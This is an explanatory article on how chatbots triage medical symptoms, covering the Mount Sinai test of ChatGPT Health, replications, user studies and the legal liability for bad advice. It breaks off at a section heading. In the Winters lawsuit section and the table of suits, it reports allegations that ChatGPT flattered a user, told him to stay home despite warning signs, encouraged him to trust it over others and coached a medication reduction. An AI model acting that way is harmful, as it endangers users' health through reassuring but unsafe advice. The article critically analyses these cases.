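Two days after the launch, a team at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai in New York began a three-day test, reported in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026). The team wrote 30 clinical scenarios from 21 fields of medicine. Each had two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as blood tests and vital signs, which made 60 vignettes.

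The team entered every vignette 16 times, each time in a new conversation, to cover every combination of four details: whether the patient was Black or white, whether the patient was a man or a woman, whether a friend or relative had offered an opinion, and whether there was a barrier to care, such as a lack of insurance. This produced 960 responses. In each one, ChatGPT Health had to choose a letter from A (monitor at home) to D (go to the emergency department now).

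Three doctors on the team used clinical guidelines to set the correct answers, and they agreed closely. For half the vignettes they accepted only one level of care. The rest were "edge cases", in which two neighbouring levels were reasonable. The main results come from the vignettes with only one accepted level.

| Correct level of care | Vignettes | Correct responses |
|---|---|---|
| A: monitor at home | 8 | 35.2% |
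| B: see a doctor within weeks | 8 | 93.0% |
| C: see a doctor within 24–48 hours | 10 | 76.9% |
| D: emergency department now | 4 | 48.4% |

The rounded figures in the paper's abstract, 35% for non-urgent cases and 48% for emergencies, are accuracy rates. They are easy to mistake for error rates because they come straight after a phrase about "the most dangerous failures", and epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high‑risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026) made that mistake. ChatGPT Health actually over-triaged 64.8% of the non-urgent cases and under-triaged 51.6% of the emergencies.

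The over-triage was mostly mild. ChatGPT Health sent none of the non-urgent patients to an emergency department. When it over-triaged them, it usually advised a doctor's appointment within weeks, which wastes some time and money but does not crowd hospitals.

ChatGPT Health over-triaged 34% of the non-urgent cases when the vignette included test results and 95% when it did not. Someone at home with a sore throat seldom has a negative strep test and a white cell count, so the 95% figure probably better reflects the advice they would get.

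### Half of which emergencies?

The 51.6% error rate is 33 errors in 64 responses, all from four vignettes about two patients. One was a 36-year-old with asthma who was still wheezing after using a rescue inhaler four times. The other was a 23-year-old with type 1 diabetes and diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin lets acids build up in the blood. The asthma patient accounted for 28 of the 33 errors.

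ChatGPT Health's explanations suggest that it had the relevant facts. In the asthma case, it mentioned that the patient's carbon dioxide was slightly raised, an early sign that breathing is failing, but discounted this because the patient could still speak in full sentences. In the diabetic case, it identified early or mild ketoacidosis and still recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, although even mild ketoacidosis is an emergency.

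One reviewer questioned the small number of emergencies in the study, according to the *Peer Review File* published alongside it in *Nature Medicine*. In response, the team tested four textbook emergencies (stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a tear in the aorta) on 27 January. ChatGPT Health sent the patient to hospital in all 128 responses. Including these cases in the original set would have lowered the headline rate from 52% to 17%.

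Neither percentage estimates how often real users with an emergency get bad advice, because each depends on which emergencies the researchers picked. The contrast between the two sets is more informative. ChatGPT Health recognised obvious emergencies but missed some that were still developing. These may matter most for a chatbot, because a person whose asthma is slowly getting worse has time to consult one, while a family that sees someone's face droop may ring for an ambulance without asking anyone.

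The same reviewer pointed out that the 16 variations had little effect on the answers, so the 960 tests were not independent. The effective sample size for the main emergency result is closer to two.

That also limits what the study can show about race. ChatGPT Health under-triaged 17.0% of Black patients and 14.3% of white patients, a difference well within what chance could produce. In the ketoacidosis case with test results, it under-triaged four of eight Black patients and one of eight white patients. Chance could easily produce that gap too, but the study was too small to rule out a real difference.

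### A friend's opinion and a crisis banner

Some versions of each vignette included a remark such as "My friend said it's nothing serious", and in others the friend raised a false alarm. Among the edge cases, ChatGPT Health changed its recommendation in 8 of 240 responses without a remark and in 32 of 240 with one.

Ramaswamy and colleagues report this as an odds ratio of 11.7, with a confidence interval from 3.7 to 36.6. Changes became four times as common, not 11.7 times, and the odds ratio comes from a statistical model that allows for differences between cases. The abstract describes friends and relatives who played symptoms down, but only 21 of the 40 changes were towards less urgent care. Of the 32 changes that followed a remark, 30 stayed within the range the doctors considered acceptable, and remarks had no significant effect in cases with a single correct answer. A casual opinion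 can sway the advice in borderline cases, though it rarely made the advice unsafe in this study.

The findings on suicide are more worrying. ChatGPT Health can display a "Help is available" banner with a link to the American 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline. The team tested seven scenarios about suicidal thoughts, each with and without medical findings, and the banner appeared in only 4 of the 14 vignettes. In one scenario, where the patient had thought of a method, the banner appeared in all 16 responses when the message described only symptoms and history. It appeared in none of the 16 when the message also included normal blood test results, which don't measure suicide risk.

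The published paper calls this pattern "paradoxically inverted", because the banner appeared more reliably for a patient who had not thought of a method than for those who had. Seven scenarios are too few to support that description, and the researchers wrote in their reply to the reviewers that no systematic relationship with severity had emerged. "Unpredictable" is more accurate, and unpredictability is already a serious fault in a safeguard. The banner is also separate from the written answer, which in the blood test scenario always advised seeing someone within 24 to 48 hours.

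### The missing follow-up questions

OpenAI welcomed research on AI in health care but objected to the study's method. According to Medical Economics' *ChatGPT Health missed half of medical emergencies in first independent safety test* (2026), a company spokesperson said that people normally use ChatGPT Health in conversations, where they can answer follow-up questions and add context. The spokesperson also said that only a limited number of people had access, but according to the study's abstract, the product has millions of users.

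The objection about follow-up questions has merit. The prompt instructed the model to rely only on the information in the message and to choose a letter even if it would normally ask a question first. A telephone nurse working under those rules would be much less useful because she couldn't question the caller.

Digital Health Insights reports that the Mount Sinai team acknowledged the product's design but pointed out that the vignettes gave clear, standardised information. The team argues that if ChatGPT Health fails with a clear history, it is unlikely to do better with a muddled one. This is only partly right, because a chatbot that asks good questions can recover some of what real users leave out. Responding to a reviewer, the researchers accepted that only direct testing could show whether ChatGPT Health does better or worse with real users than with the vignettes. The published paper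 nonetheless describes the test as conservative.

In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) at Macquarie University in Sydney reran the 60 vignettes on six general-purpose models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They first used the original prompt. They then had each case rewritten as a patient would put it, without changing the facts, and let the models answer in prose. Two AI models judged which of the four levels each prose answer matched. The table shows how many responses under-triaged each emergency, with both counts where the judges differed.

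| Emergency | ChatGPT Health, original prompt | Six models, original prompt | Six models, prose answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma, symptoms only | 15 of 16 | 8 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Asthma, with findings | 13 of 16 | 0 of 12 | 4 or 5 of 12 |
| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 0 of 16 | 0 of 12 | 6 or 9 of 12 |
| Ketoacidosis, with findings | 5 of 16 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

Across the four cases, under-triage rose from 17% with the original prompt to 50% when the models could answer freely in prose. When the researchers gave the models the patient's wording but required a single-letter answer, under-triage fell to 21%.

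Much of the rise comes from the four-letter scale, which has nothing between "now" and "within 24–48 hours", so sensible same-day advice counts as under-triage. Every prose answer counted as under-triage was scored as C, the 24–48 hour option, but the advice was usually more urgent than that. For the diabetic patient without test results, the models typically advised checking glucose and ketones at once, being seen the same day, and going to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient could not take them. NHS Pathways, by contrast, has dispositions of one, two and six hours for such cases.

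About 60% of all prose answers made the advice depend on something the model did not know, and 37% asked the patient a direct question. Fraile Navarro and colleagues therefore regard their test as only the first turn of a conversation. They want researchers to script the patient's replies in advance, so that a model can ask its questions before anyone scores its advice. OpenAI could run such a test with the Mount Sinai vignettes, which are public. That would be a much better response to the study than a description of how the product is meant to work.

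The replication is weaker as a defence of ChatGPT Health, which the Macquarie group did not test. The group compared its results with ChatGPT Health's answers to one version of each of the four vignettes, in which the patient was a white man with no obstacle to care and no opinion from a friend. ChatGPT Health made only one error on those four versions, which looks much better than its 33 errors on all 64. But one of its three correct answers was on the symptoms-only asthma case, and it got the other 15 versions of that case wrong. When the group ran all 16 versions of the two symptoms-only emergencies on other models, Claude Opus 4.6 recommended emergency care in only 7 asthma responses and 9 ketoacidosis responses, while GPT-5.2 recommended it every time.

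The two teams also disagree about the asthma patient. Ramaswamy told NBC News that any doctor would send that patient to the emergency room. The doctor who reviewed cases for the Macquarie group did not think the emergency room was the only defensible answer. One doctor's view counts for less than the agreement of three who worked from guidelines, though all three co-wrote the study. Even if the emergency room is not essential, "within 24–48 hours" is hard to defend for someone whose inhaler has failed four times. When the six models could answer in prose, their advice was that this patient should be seen within hours.

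In an earlier version of its paper, the Macquarie group attributed the failures to the test's format, "not model capability", but it withdrew that claim after its fuller replication. The narrower conclusion is sound. The 52% does not measure how often ChatGPT Health misleads people with emergencies, but nobody has shown that the true figure is low.

### When people use the chatbot

OpenAI assumes in its reply that a conversation will bring out what a single message omits. A randomised study led by the University of Oxford, which *Nature Medicine* also published in 2026, had already tested this with 1,298 members of the British public. Doctors wrote ten medical scenarios. Participants imagined themselves as the patient, tried to name possible conditions, and chose one of five levels of care, from self-care to calling an ambulance.

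The researchers randomly assigned some participants to consult GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, three models from 2024. The control group could use whatever they normally would at home, which was often a search engine. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

Tested alone, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. People who used the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. They did no better than the control group on either measure.

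Users chose the wrong level of care most of the time, although Healthcare Brew (2026) reported that the models did. When people were involved, accuracy fell by about 60 percentage points for naming the condition but only about 12 for choosing the level of care. The models got 44% of triage decisions wrong on their own. Better conversation could have recovered the 12 points, but correcting the other errors required better triage by the models.

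A user can still make the wrong choice even when the model is able to answer correctly, because several steps have to go right in turn. Suppose the 55-year-old man with the tight chest asks a chatbot about it.

The user first has to mention the relevant facts, and he may not know which ones they are. He may write about his supper and leave out that his father died of a heart attack at 58. A scenario written by a doctor would include his father's death.

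Small differences in wording can change a model's reply. Two participants in the Oxford study described much the same symptoms of bleeding around the brain. The model told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

The user also has to pick the right part of the answer. If the chatbot lists reflux, a strained muscle and a heart attack, he may choose the one he hopes is true. In the Oxford study, the models mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds of conversations, about twice as often as participants named one afterwards.

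And he has to act on the advice, which many users of NHS 111 Online failed to do in full.

These losses multiply. In a hypothetical case where 80% of users mention the crucial symptom, the model gives the right advice to 90% of them, and 70% of those follow it, about half of all users end up with the right care. Raising the model's accuracy from 90% to 99% would bring the total only to 55%, which shows why a better model helps less than its maker might expect.

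The study's participants were not ill, and people in real pain may read more or less carefully. The models it tested are old, and OpenAI says newer ones ask for missing context more often. The size of the gap today is therefore unknown. The researchers' warning about shortcuts is likely to stay relevant for longer. When they had AI models play the patients, the simulated conversations did not predict how real people would fail.

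Sumant Ranji directs CODEX, a centre for better diagnosis at the University of California, San Francisco. Discussing the Oxford and Mount Sinai studies together in *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, he wrote that real-world triage will be the "litmus test" and that human clinicians are currently better at it. He may well be right, but neither study compared clinicians and chatbots on the same patients. The Oxford control group, made up of ordinary people, used a search engine, which is the more useful comparison for anyone who cannot reach a doctor late at night.

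### HealthBench and who marks it

OpenAI measures its models mainly with its own tests. The best known is HealthBench, a set of 5,000 conversations about health. The Mount Sinai team told their reviewers that 262 doctors listed types of situation, which then became synthetic conversations. Experts made up these cases, as they did the Mount Sinai vignettes.

The model being tested writes the next reply in each conversation. Doctors have written a list of criteria for judging that reply, and each criterion adds or subtracts points. In the original 2025 version, OpenAI used its model GPT-4.1 to check which criteria each reply met. OpenAI also runs the test and announces the results.

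This avoids the forced letter, and it can reward a model for asking a good question. Its weakness for triage is that it adds unlike things together. A scheme for the man with the tight chest might give 10 points for telling him to call an ambulance, 5 for asking whether the pain spreads, 5 for explaining the possible causes and 4 for plain language. A reply that did everything except mention the ambulance would score 14 out of 24, or 58%. So would a reply that told him in plain language to call an ambulance and did nothing else. Doctors can add heavy penalties for dangerous advice, but readers still cannot tell from an average over thousands of conversations how many emergencies the model missed.

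HealthBench also evaluates only the reply, so it cannot measure whether a user would have understood or followed the advice, which is where many of the Oxford participants went wrong.

OpenAI also published *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (June 2026), which compares models' answers to representative health conversations with answers written by doctors who had unlimited time and internet access but no AI. A separate panel of doctors reviewed 3,500 responses in all and rated GPT-5.5 Instant's answers above the doctors' answers on every criterion. The panel also found that the model less often missed warning signs or failed to refer someone to care. This is better evidence than an AI grader's score, because doctors judged the answers and the comparison was with other doctors. But the comparison was limited to written answers, whereas a doctor on the telephone would have asked questions,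 and a panel reading a reply cannot find out what happened to the person seeking advice.

The company also monitors real conversations automatically. It reported that the share of health responses with a possible factual problem had fallen by 71% in two months. That could mean a fall from 10% to 2.9% or from 1% to 0.29%, and with billions of health messages a week, either would leave millions of flawed replies. A reply can also be factually accurate and still be poor triage, for example if it correctly describes acid reflux to someone who is having a heart attack.

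Only OpenAI can do this kind of monitoring. It is ChatGPT's closest equivalent to the call audits at NHS 111, except that the company chooses what to look for and what to publish. When OpenAI extended the health features to all American adults in July, it cited extensive testing by doctors and better scores for GPT-5.6 on HealthBench Professional, a harder version of HealthBench. In March, John Mafi, a primary care doctor at the University of California, Los Angeles, had called for a controlled trial before any such product was rolled out.

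### Newer models

Independent results for models from mid-2026 look better. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* scored 150 responses from each of three chatbots to questions about breathing and the lungs. For each chatbot, 50 of the responses were to high-risk questions.

| | ChatGPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Grok 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
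| Under-triage, all responses | 4.7% | 9.3% | 13.3% |
| Over-triage, all responses | 5.3% | 6.7% | 7.3% |
| Under-triage, high-risk questions | 8% | 16% | 22% |
| Recognised every warning sign, high-risk questions | 88% | 78% | 68% |

The 8% for ChatGPT-5.5 and the 52% for ChatGPT Health in January can't be compared to measure improvement, because the cases and scoring differed. The 8% is also only four responses out of 50, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 2% to 19%. Comparing the three chatbots with each other is more useful, because they all answered the same questions. Grok 4.1 under-triaged nearly three times as many high-risk questions as ChatGPT-5.5, and people choosing between the two apps have no easy way to know that.

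Asking a chatbot how sure it is would not help users spot bad advice either. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (April 2026) required each chatbot to choose a level of care and rate its confidence. The chatbots under-triaged 23 psychiatric emergencies and gave a high confidence rating every time. They gave high ratings to almost all their answers, so the ratings could not have warned users of the errors. In the Mount Sinai test, ChatGPT Health reported an average confidence of 79% when it was right and 76% when it was wrong, and the difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers compared answers to the same vignette.

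Changing a model's instructions may have a larger effect. Fraile Navarro and colleagues told several models to reason like a front-line clinician and to consider separately how serious a condition might be and how soon someone must see the patient. With those instructions, GPT-5.3 Instant gave an acceptable answer in 90% of the Mount Sinai vignettes, up from 74% when it answered the same patient messages in prose without them. This was a single run, but it suggests that a developer could improve triage without training a new model. A change in instructions could also make triage worse while the model's name stayed the same.

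Connected medical records add another uncertainty. In the January test, including medical findings greatly reduced needless appointments. But ChatGPT Health under-triaged 56% of emergencies with findings and 47% without them, a difference that could be due to chance, and in one suicide scenario, adding normal blood test results made the crisis banner disappear. A user who connects years of normal results may get less urgent advice about a sore throat, but also about an emergency that those results cannot rule out.

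## Liability from nurse lines to chatbots

Patients can sue over bad triage advice whether or not device law covers the service that gave it. Liability law therefore already applies in principle to general-purpose models, although by early December 2026 no court had decided a claim about a chatbot's triage of physical symptoms. Claims about telephone advice are much older, and most allege negligence. To prove negligence, a patient must show that the adviser owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused harm for which a court can award money.

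### Three calls to a nurse line

In October 1992 Sheena Shannon, who was over five months pregnant with her first child, had worsening abdominal pain. Her obstetrician, Larry McNulty, blamed a fibroid. When she asked whether she might be in early labour, he said he had just examined her and she was not. Her health insurer, HealthAmerica, ran an emergency advice line staffed by registered nurses, and she rang it on three successive days. On the first two, the nurse told her to ring McNulty again. On the third, one of HealthAmerica's doctors sent her to a hospital an hour away to have her back examined. She gave birth that night, and her son lived for two days.

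The trial judge in *Shannon v. McNulty* dismissed the Shannons' claim against HealthAmerica without letting the jury decide it. In 1998, the Superior Court of Pennsylvania reversed that ruling and ordered a new trial because the Shannons had offered evidence on every element of the claim.

| Element | Evidence against HealthAmerica |
|---|---|
| Duty | Its membership card told her to ring the line or her doctor with medical questions |
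| Breach | A medical expert testified that she should have gone to hospital for examination after each call |
| Causation | He testified that the delay increased the risk to the baby, and that even an hour or two on the last night could have mattered |
| Damage | The baby's death |

The court decided only that a jury should consider whether HealthAmerica was liable, but Relias Media's *Pennsylvania sets stage for more HMO liability* presented the ruling as a finding of liability.

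HealthAmerica treated the case as one about McNulty's obstetric care, but the court said the company had provided its own medical service, telephone advice, and had to provide it in a medically reasonable way. The judges relied partly on section 323 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American case law. It applies to anyone who undertakes, "gratuitously or for consideration", to provide a service that someone else needs for protection. The rule therefore covers free services as well as paid ones, which matters for chatbots. A careless provider can be liable for physical harm if the carelessness increased the risk of that harm, or if the person was harmed by relying on the service. Under this rule, the Shannons did not have to prove that their son would certainly have lived.

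### A receptionist's mistake

In English law, an employer can owe a duty of care over advice from staff who have no clinical training. Michael Darnley, aged 26, went to an emergency department in Croydon in May 2010 after an attacker struck him on the head. He told the receptionist he felt as if he was about to collapse. She told him he would have to wait up to four or five hours, when in fact a triage nurse would have seen him within 30 minutes. He left after 19 minutes to take paracetamol at home, collapsed within the hour and suffered permanent brain damage.

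Two lower courts rejected his claim, partly because he had chosen to leave. The UK Supreme Court disagreed in *Darnley v Croydon Health Services NHS Trust* (2018) and sent the case back for a judge to set the damages. The hospital trust owed the duty of care, so it did not matter that a receptionist had given the information. Her training did affect the standard of care. She could not be expected to give medical advice, but an averagely competent receptionist would not have misled a patient about how soon he could get help.

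On causation, the court relied on the trial judge's findings that Darnley would have stayed if he had known about the 30 minutes, and would have made a nearly full recovery. It was foreseeable that someone facing a wait of four or five hours might leave, so his decision to leave did not break the link between the mistake and the injury. *The Impatient Patient and the Unreceptive Receptionist* (2019), a commentary in *Medical Law Review*, generally praised the reasoning on duty and breach but called the treatment of causation problematic.

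The judgment also discusses an earlier case, *Kent v Griffiths*, in which the London Ambulance Service was liable for a late ambulance, partly because a call handler had wrongly assured the caller that it would arrive shortly. The same reasoning could apply to a lay handler at NHS 111 who gives a caller misleading information.

### Why patients could prove these claims

The Shannons knew who had advised them, and HealthAmerica called two of its triage nurses to testify. In Darnley's case, nobody established which of two receptionists had spoken to him, and neither remembered the conversation. He could still win because the trust was responsible for both receptionists.

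Both cases also had a standard to measure the advice against. The Shannons' expert described what a competent nurse would have done, and the Croydon receptionists described what they usually told patients with head injuries. Many telephone lines use written protocols, which would provide further evidence.

Neither judgment mentions a recording. Mrs Shannon testified about her calls, and the judge in Darnley's case believed the friend who had gone to the hospital with him. A patient without a witness would have more trouble proving what was said. Finally, both defendants were organisations that could pay. NHS Resolution, which handles claims against the NHS in England, published a summary of the Darnley ruling, *Supreme Court Judgment* (2018).

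A closed claim is one that has ended in payment, judgment or abandonment, so researchers can read the whole file. In *Patient Safety and Telephone Medicine*, Katz, Kaltsounis and colleagues (2008) reviewed 32 closed American claims about telephone care and found poor documentation and faulty triage in most of them. Patients may be more likely to sue, and insurers to settle, when notes are missing, so poor documentation is probably less common in telephone care overall than in these claims.

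Some failures have little to do with medical judgement. *Patient safety in remote primary care encounters* examines 95 British safety incidents, nearly all involving telephone calls. In one fictionalised case, a woman in her seventies rang her GP surgery with sudden breathlessness. The receptionist promised to list her for an emergency call-back, but was distracted by a patient in the waiting room and forgot. The woman died that afternoon. After *Darnley*, her family would need to show only that a competent receptionist would have passed on the message and that an earlier response would probably have saved her, not that the receptionist had clinical training.

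### The Winters lawsuit

The suit closest to these cases is Scott Winters's claim against OpenAI, filed in San Francisco in July 2026. Winters, a pastor, used GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since retired. Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026), drafted by his lawyers, gives his side, and no court has tested it.

In October 2024 a man asked ChatGPT why his thigh was going numb. It told him when to seek medical attention and said it was important to consult a healthcare provider. His lawyers allege that these reminders disappeared as his questions became more frequent and more personal.

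In June 2025 he began to have severe dizzy spells, including one while he was preaching. ChatGPT told him that he had dysautonomia, a disorder of the nerves that control functions such as heart rate and blood pressure. It endorsed his staying in a recliner and suggested that his condition would not count as serious until he had 8 to 10 more episodes. In July he mentioned tenderness in his groin, which ChatGPT called "not something dangerous". Soon afterwards he nearly died from blood clots in both lungs. His doctors thought his lack of movement had probably caused them.

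OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri responded that ChatGPT is not a doctor and should never replace medical care, according to Reuters' *ChatGPT advice kept man from seeking medical treatment* (2026). He also argued that treating chatbots as the whole explanation for people's medical decisions "oversimplifies a much bigger challenge".

### One wrong answer, element by element

Most bad triage will look less dramatic than months of alleged misdiagnosis. Suppose the man with the tight chest asks a chatbot about it once, and it replies that he probably has reflux and can wait until morning. He has a heart attack overnight and survives with a badly damaged heart.

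The user can easily prove damage. Duty is harder to prove, because a maker that calls its product an information tool will deny that it undertook to look after him. HealthAmerica, by contrast, had advertised a medical line and staffed it with nurses. But a chatbot maker that invites people to ask about test results and lets them connect their medical records has gone some way towards offering a health service. The fact that the user paid nothing would not defeat a claim under section 323.

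Breach may be the hardest element to prove. A nurse's employer is generally vicariously liable for a single careless mistake she makes, even if it trained and supervised her well. A chatbot is not a person who can be negligent, so a claimant would have to show that the company itself was careless in designing, testing or monitoring the product. The company could reply that it tested the model thoroughly and that any system handling millions of questions will sometimes be wrong. A California law in force since January 2026 prevents defendants from escaping liability by arguing that an AI system acted autonomously, but the claimant still has to prove the other elements.

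He would, however, have an excellent record of the advice. Winters's lawyers could quote ChatGPT word for word and graph when the disclaimers faded, which few callers to a nurse line could do from their own files. He would lose much of this advantage if he had deleted the conversation. An expert would also want to know how often the model gave the same answer to the same question. For a retired model such as GPT-4o, OpenAI may be the only source of the version to test.

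To prove causation, the man has to persuade the court that he would have gone to hospital if the chatbot had told him to. The company could dispute this, since about a third of the NHS 111 Online users surveyed did not follow all the advice they received. He also has to prove that earlier treatment would have helped. In England, he has to show that it would more likely than not have left him better off, so he would lose if it would have given him only a 40% chance of avoiding the damage. Californian courts have generally taken the same approach. Pennsylvania's courts are more generous to claimants, as the Shannons found. Under the stricter rule, a chatbot could slightly worsen the chances of thousands of people without any of them being able to win a claim.

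His choice to stay at home may reduce his compensation without defeating the claim. Staying at home is a foreseeable response to being told to do so, so the reasoning in *Darnley* would help him. A California jury can divide responsibility. If it valued his loss at $1 million and found him 40% responsible for ignoring a friend who told him to call an ambulance, he would receive $600,000.

The same argument is stronger against Winters. He told ChatGPT that people at his church thought he was crazy for not going to hospital, and his wife is a registered nurse. Emergency staff who examined him after the episode in church told him he appeared stable. His lawyers reply that ChatGPT encouraged him to trust it over everyone else.

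His doctors thought that smaller clots might have caused the earlier dizziness. If so, some clots may have formed before he began resting in the recliner. That would weaken the claim that ChatGPT's advice to rest caused them, but strengthen the claim that ChatGPT delayed a diagnosis that could have spared him the larger event.

### Disclaimers and terms of use

Companies try to limit these claims in advance. OpenAI's terms for American users have capped its liability at $100 or a year's fees, whichever is more, and sent most disputes to arbitration. Courts don't always enforce such terms. In *Tunkl v. Regents* (1963), California's Supreme Court refused to enforce a release that a hospital had required a patient to sign before admission. That precedent may not extend to chatbots, because they are less essential than hospitals. In Britain, a business cannot use a consumer contract to exclude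 liability for death or injury caused by its negligence.

A disclaimer may be more useful as evidence of what a reasonable user would have believed. Tech Justice Law calls the notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes "small" and "meager", and alleges that the notice did not warn users about dangerous medical advice. The FDA's doubts about adding "talk to your doctor" to specific advice also apply to this notice.

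OpenAI's rules for users may not protect it much from liability either. According to Tech Justice Law, OpenAI revised them in October 2025 to prohibit people from getting personalised medical advice without a licensed professional's involvement. Less than three months later, it launched ChatGPT Health, so a jury might reasonably question how seriously OpenAI expected people to take the prohibition.

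### A product, a service or speech

Negligence by a developer is hard to prove, so many claimants also rely on product liability. In California, the maker of a defective product can be liable even if it took reasonable care. A claimant can prove a design defect by showing that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or that the design's risks outweighed its benefits. McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025) describes these theories in connection with *Shamblin v. OpenAI*, a suit over a young man's suicide.

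These claims depend on treating a chatbot as a product. In 1991 a federal appeals court rejected a product claim by two people who had relied on a mushroom encyclopedia and needed liver transplants after eating what they picked, holding that the ideas in a book are not a product. But it distinguished books from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them much as they use a compass. A chatbot produces words, as a book does, but people use it as pilots use a chart, to decide what to do next.

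A mother sued Character.AI, an AI companion company, after her son's suicide, and in May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed. The judge treated the app as a product for the claims about its design, and was not prepared at that stage to hold that its output was protected speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the decision.

That reasoning helps Winters more than the man with the tight chest. Winters's lawyers can point to features such as ChatGPT's memory, its flattery and the way it used his faith to keep him engaged. The man with the tight chest received one calm, wrong answer, so he would have to argue that a triage error is a design defect, perhaps because the model failed to ask whether the pain spread to his arm. Otherwise, the company could say that he was complaining about the content of the answer, as the mushroom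 gatherers had been.

OpenAI may also invoke the First Amendment, an argument that has come up in litigation over a shooting at Florida State University. A widow has argued that the amendment does not protect the company (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*), and it has never prevented patients from suing doctors for bad advice. OpenAI also asked a federal court to dismiss one woman's suit over the shooting on the grounds that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). A triage claimant would have an easier case on duty, because the person at risk is the user who asked for advice.

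Online companies may also have a defence under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which generally protects a website from liability for "information provided by another information content provider", such as a user's post. Because a chatbot composes its own answers, claimants argue that its maker is the provider. Defendants could reply that the model responds to a user's prompt and draws on what other people wrote. Chris Cox, who co-wrote Section 230, has said that it does not protect ChatGPT when the chatbot creates the content, and Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested something similar during a Supreme Court hearing in 2023. Neither remark binds a court, and the question remains unsettled. The claimants' argument is the stronger one when the model has written a personal recovery plan that appears on no other website.

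### The suits against OpenAI

Several suits about physical health were pending in late 2026, but most concern medicines or drugs.

| Filed in 2026 | Who sued | Alleged advice |
|---|---|---|
| May | Parents of a man who died of an accidental overdose | A dangerous combination of substances |
| July | Scott Winters | Stay at home despite dizziness and other symptoms |
| October | Parents of a woman with epilepsy, who died | A schedule for reducing her anti-seizure medicine |
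| October | Attorneys general of eight states | Dangerous medical advice, among many other harms |

OpenAI called the overdose heartbreaking and said it involved an earlier version of ChatGPT, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice*. Dupré (2026) reported the epilepsy suit in *Woman Dies After ChatGPT Coached Her to Decrease Dose of Medication*.

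California courts have coordinated many of the private suits in a single proceeding, as Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. This should make rulings more consistent, but judges may then settle the main legal questions in cases about suicide or delusions. Such cases often involve long, emotional conversations, so a rule based on them could be a poor fit for a single question about chest pain.

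Florida sued in June, and the eight states followed on 14 October with separate complaints that share many identical passages. The states mainly allege that OpenAI claimed its products were safe when they were not. A state that sues over misleading claims generally doesn't have to prove that a particular answer injured a particular person, which is the hardest part of the man's case. However, a company could comply by making fewer safety claims without improving its triage.

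### The EU's new product liability rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive will soon make it easier for European claimants to bring claims. It defines software as a product, including AI systems used over the internet. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. A substantial modification can bring an older product under the new rules.

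The claimant still has to prove damage, a defect and a causal link between them, but doesn't have to prove negligence. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The court must consider how the maker presents the product and how people can reasonably be expected to use it. This helps users of general-purpose models, because the makers can easily foresee questions about symptoms. Makers also remain responsible for defects caused by updates they control, and cannot exclude liability in their terms.

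The directive also makes it easier for claimants to prove their case. Suppose a woman in Lyon follows a chatbot's advice to stay at home and has a stroke. If she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, such as the results of testing the chatbot on questions about strokes. If the developer refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult for her to prove a defect, a causal link or both, the court must presume what she has shown to be likely. The developer can rebut these presumptions.

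It remains uncertain when a developer would be liable for a wrong answer. The directive's introductory text excludes information, such as the content of an e-book, so a developer may argue that a wrong answer is information and not a defect in the software. That argument seems weak when the software generated the answer for one user. The developer can also generally avoid liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time, although member states can limit this defence. One wrong answer also does not prove a defect if people are not entitled to expect the software to always be right.

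The directive does not bind Great Britain, whose product liability law dates from 1987 and leaves the status of software unclear. The Law Commission is reviewing that law.

### Chatbots that pose as clinicians

American states have also begun to legislate, mainly against AI that claims a professional's status or offers therapy.

| State | What the law restricts | Penalty or enforcement |
|---|---|---|
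| California | AI that uses terms implying that a licensed health professional is giving the advice | Professional licensing boards |
| Illinois | Providing or advertising AI therapy without a licensed professional | Up to $10,000 per violation |
| Nevada | Claiming that an AI system can provide mental or behavioural health care | Up to $15,000 per violation |

These laws address a real deception, since a person may trust a chatbot more if it is presented as a doctor. But a chatbot that is openly presented as AI can still advise someone having a heart attack to take an antacid. California's law does not set a standard for that advice, and the laws in Illinois and Nevada concern mental health.

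Claimants are therefore trying to use older laws against practising medicine without a licence. CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* reports that Winters makes this argument. The parents of the woman with epilepsy make it too, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* describes a similar claim about psychiatric treatment. In California, breaking a law that exists to prevent a certain kind of injury can create a presumption of negligence, which would solve the man's problem with breach. But if personal advice about symptoms counts as practising medicine, almost every useful answer to him would be unlawful, including advice to call an ambulance.

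### When the company cannot pay

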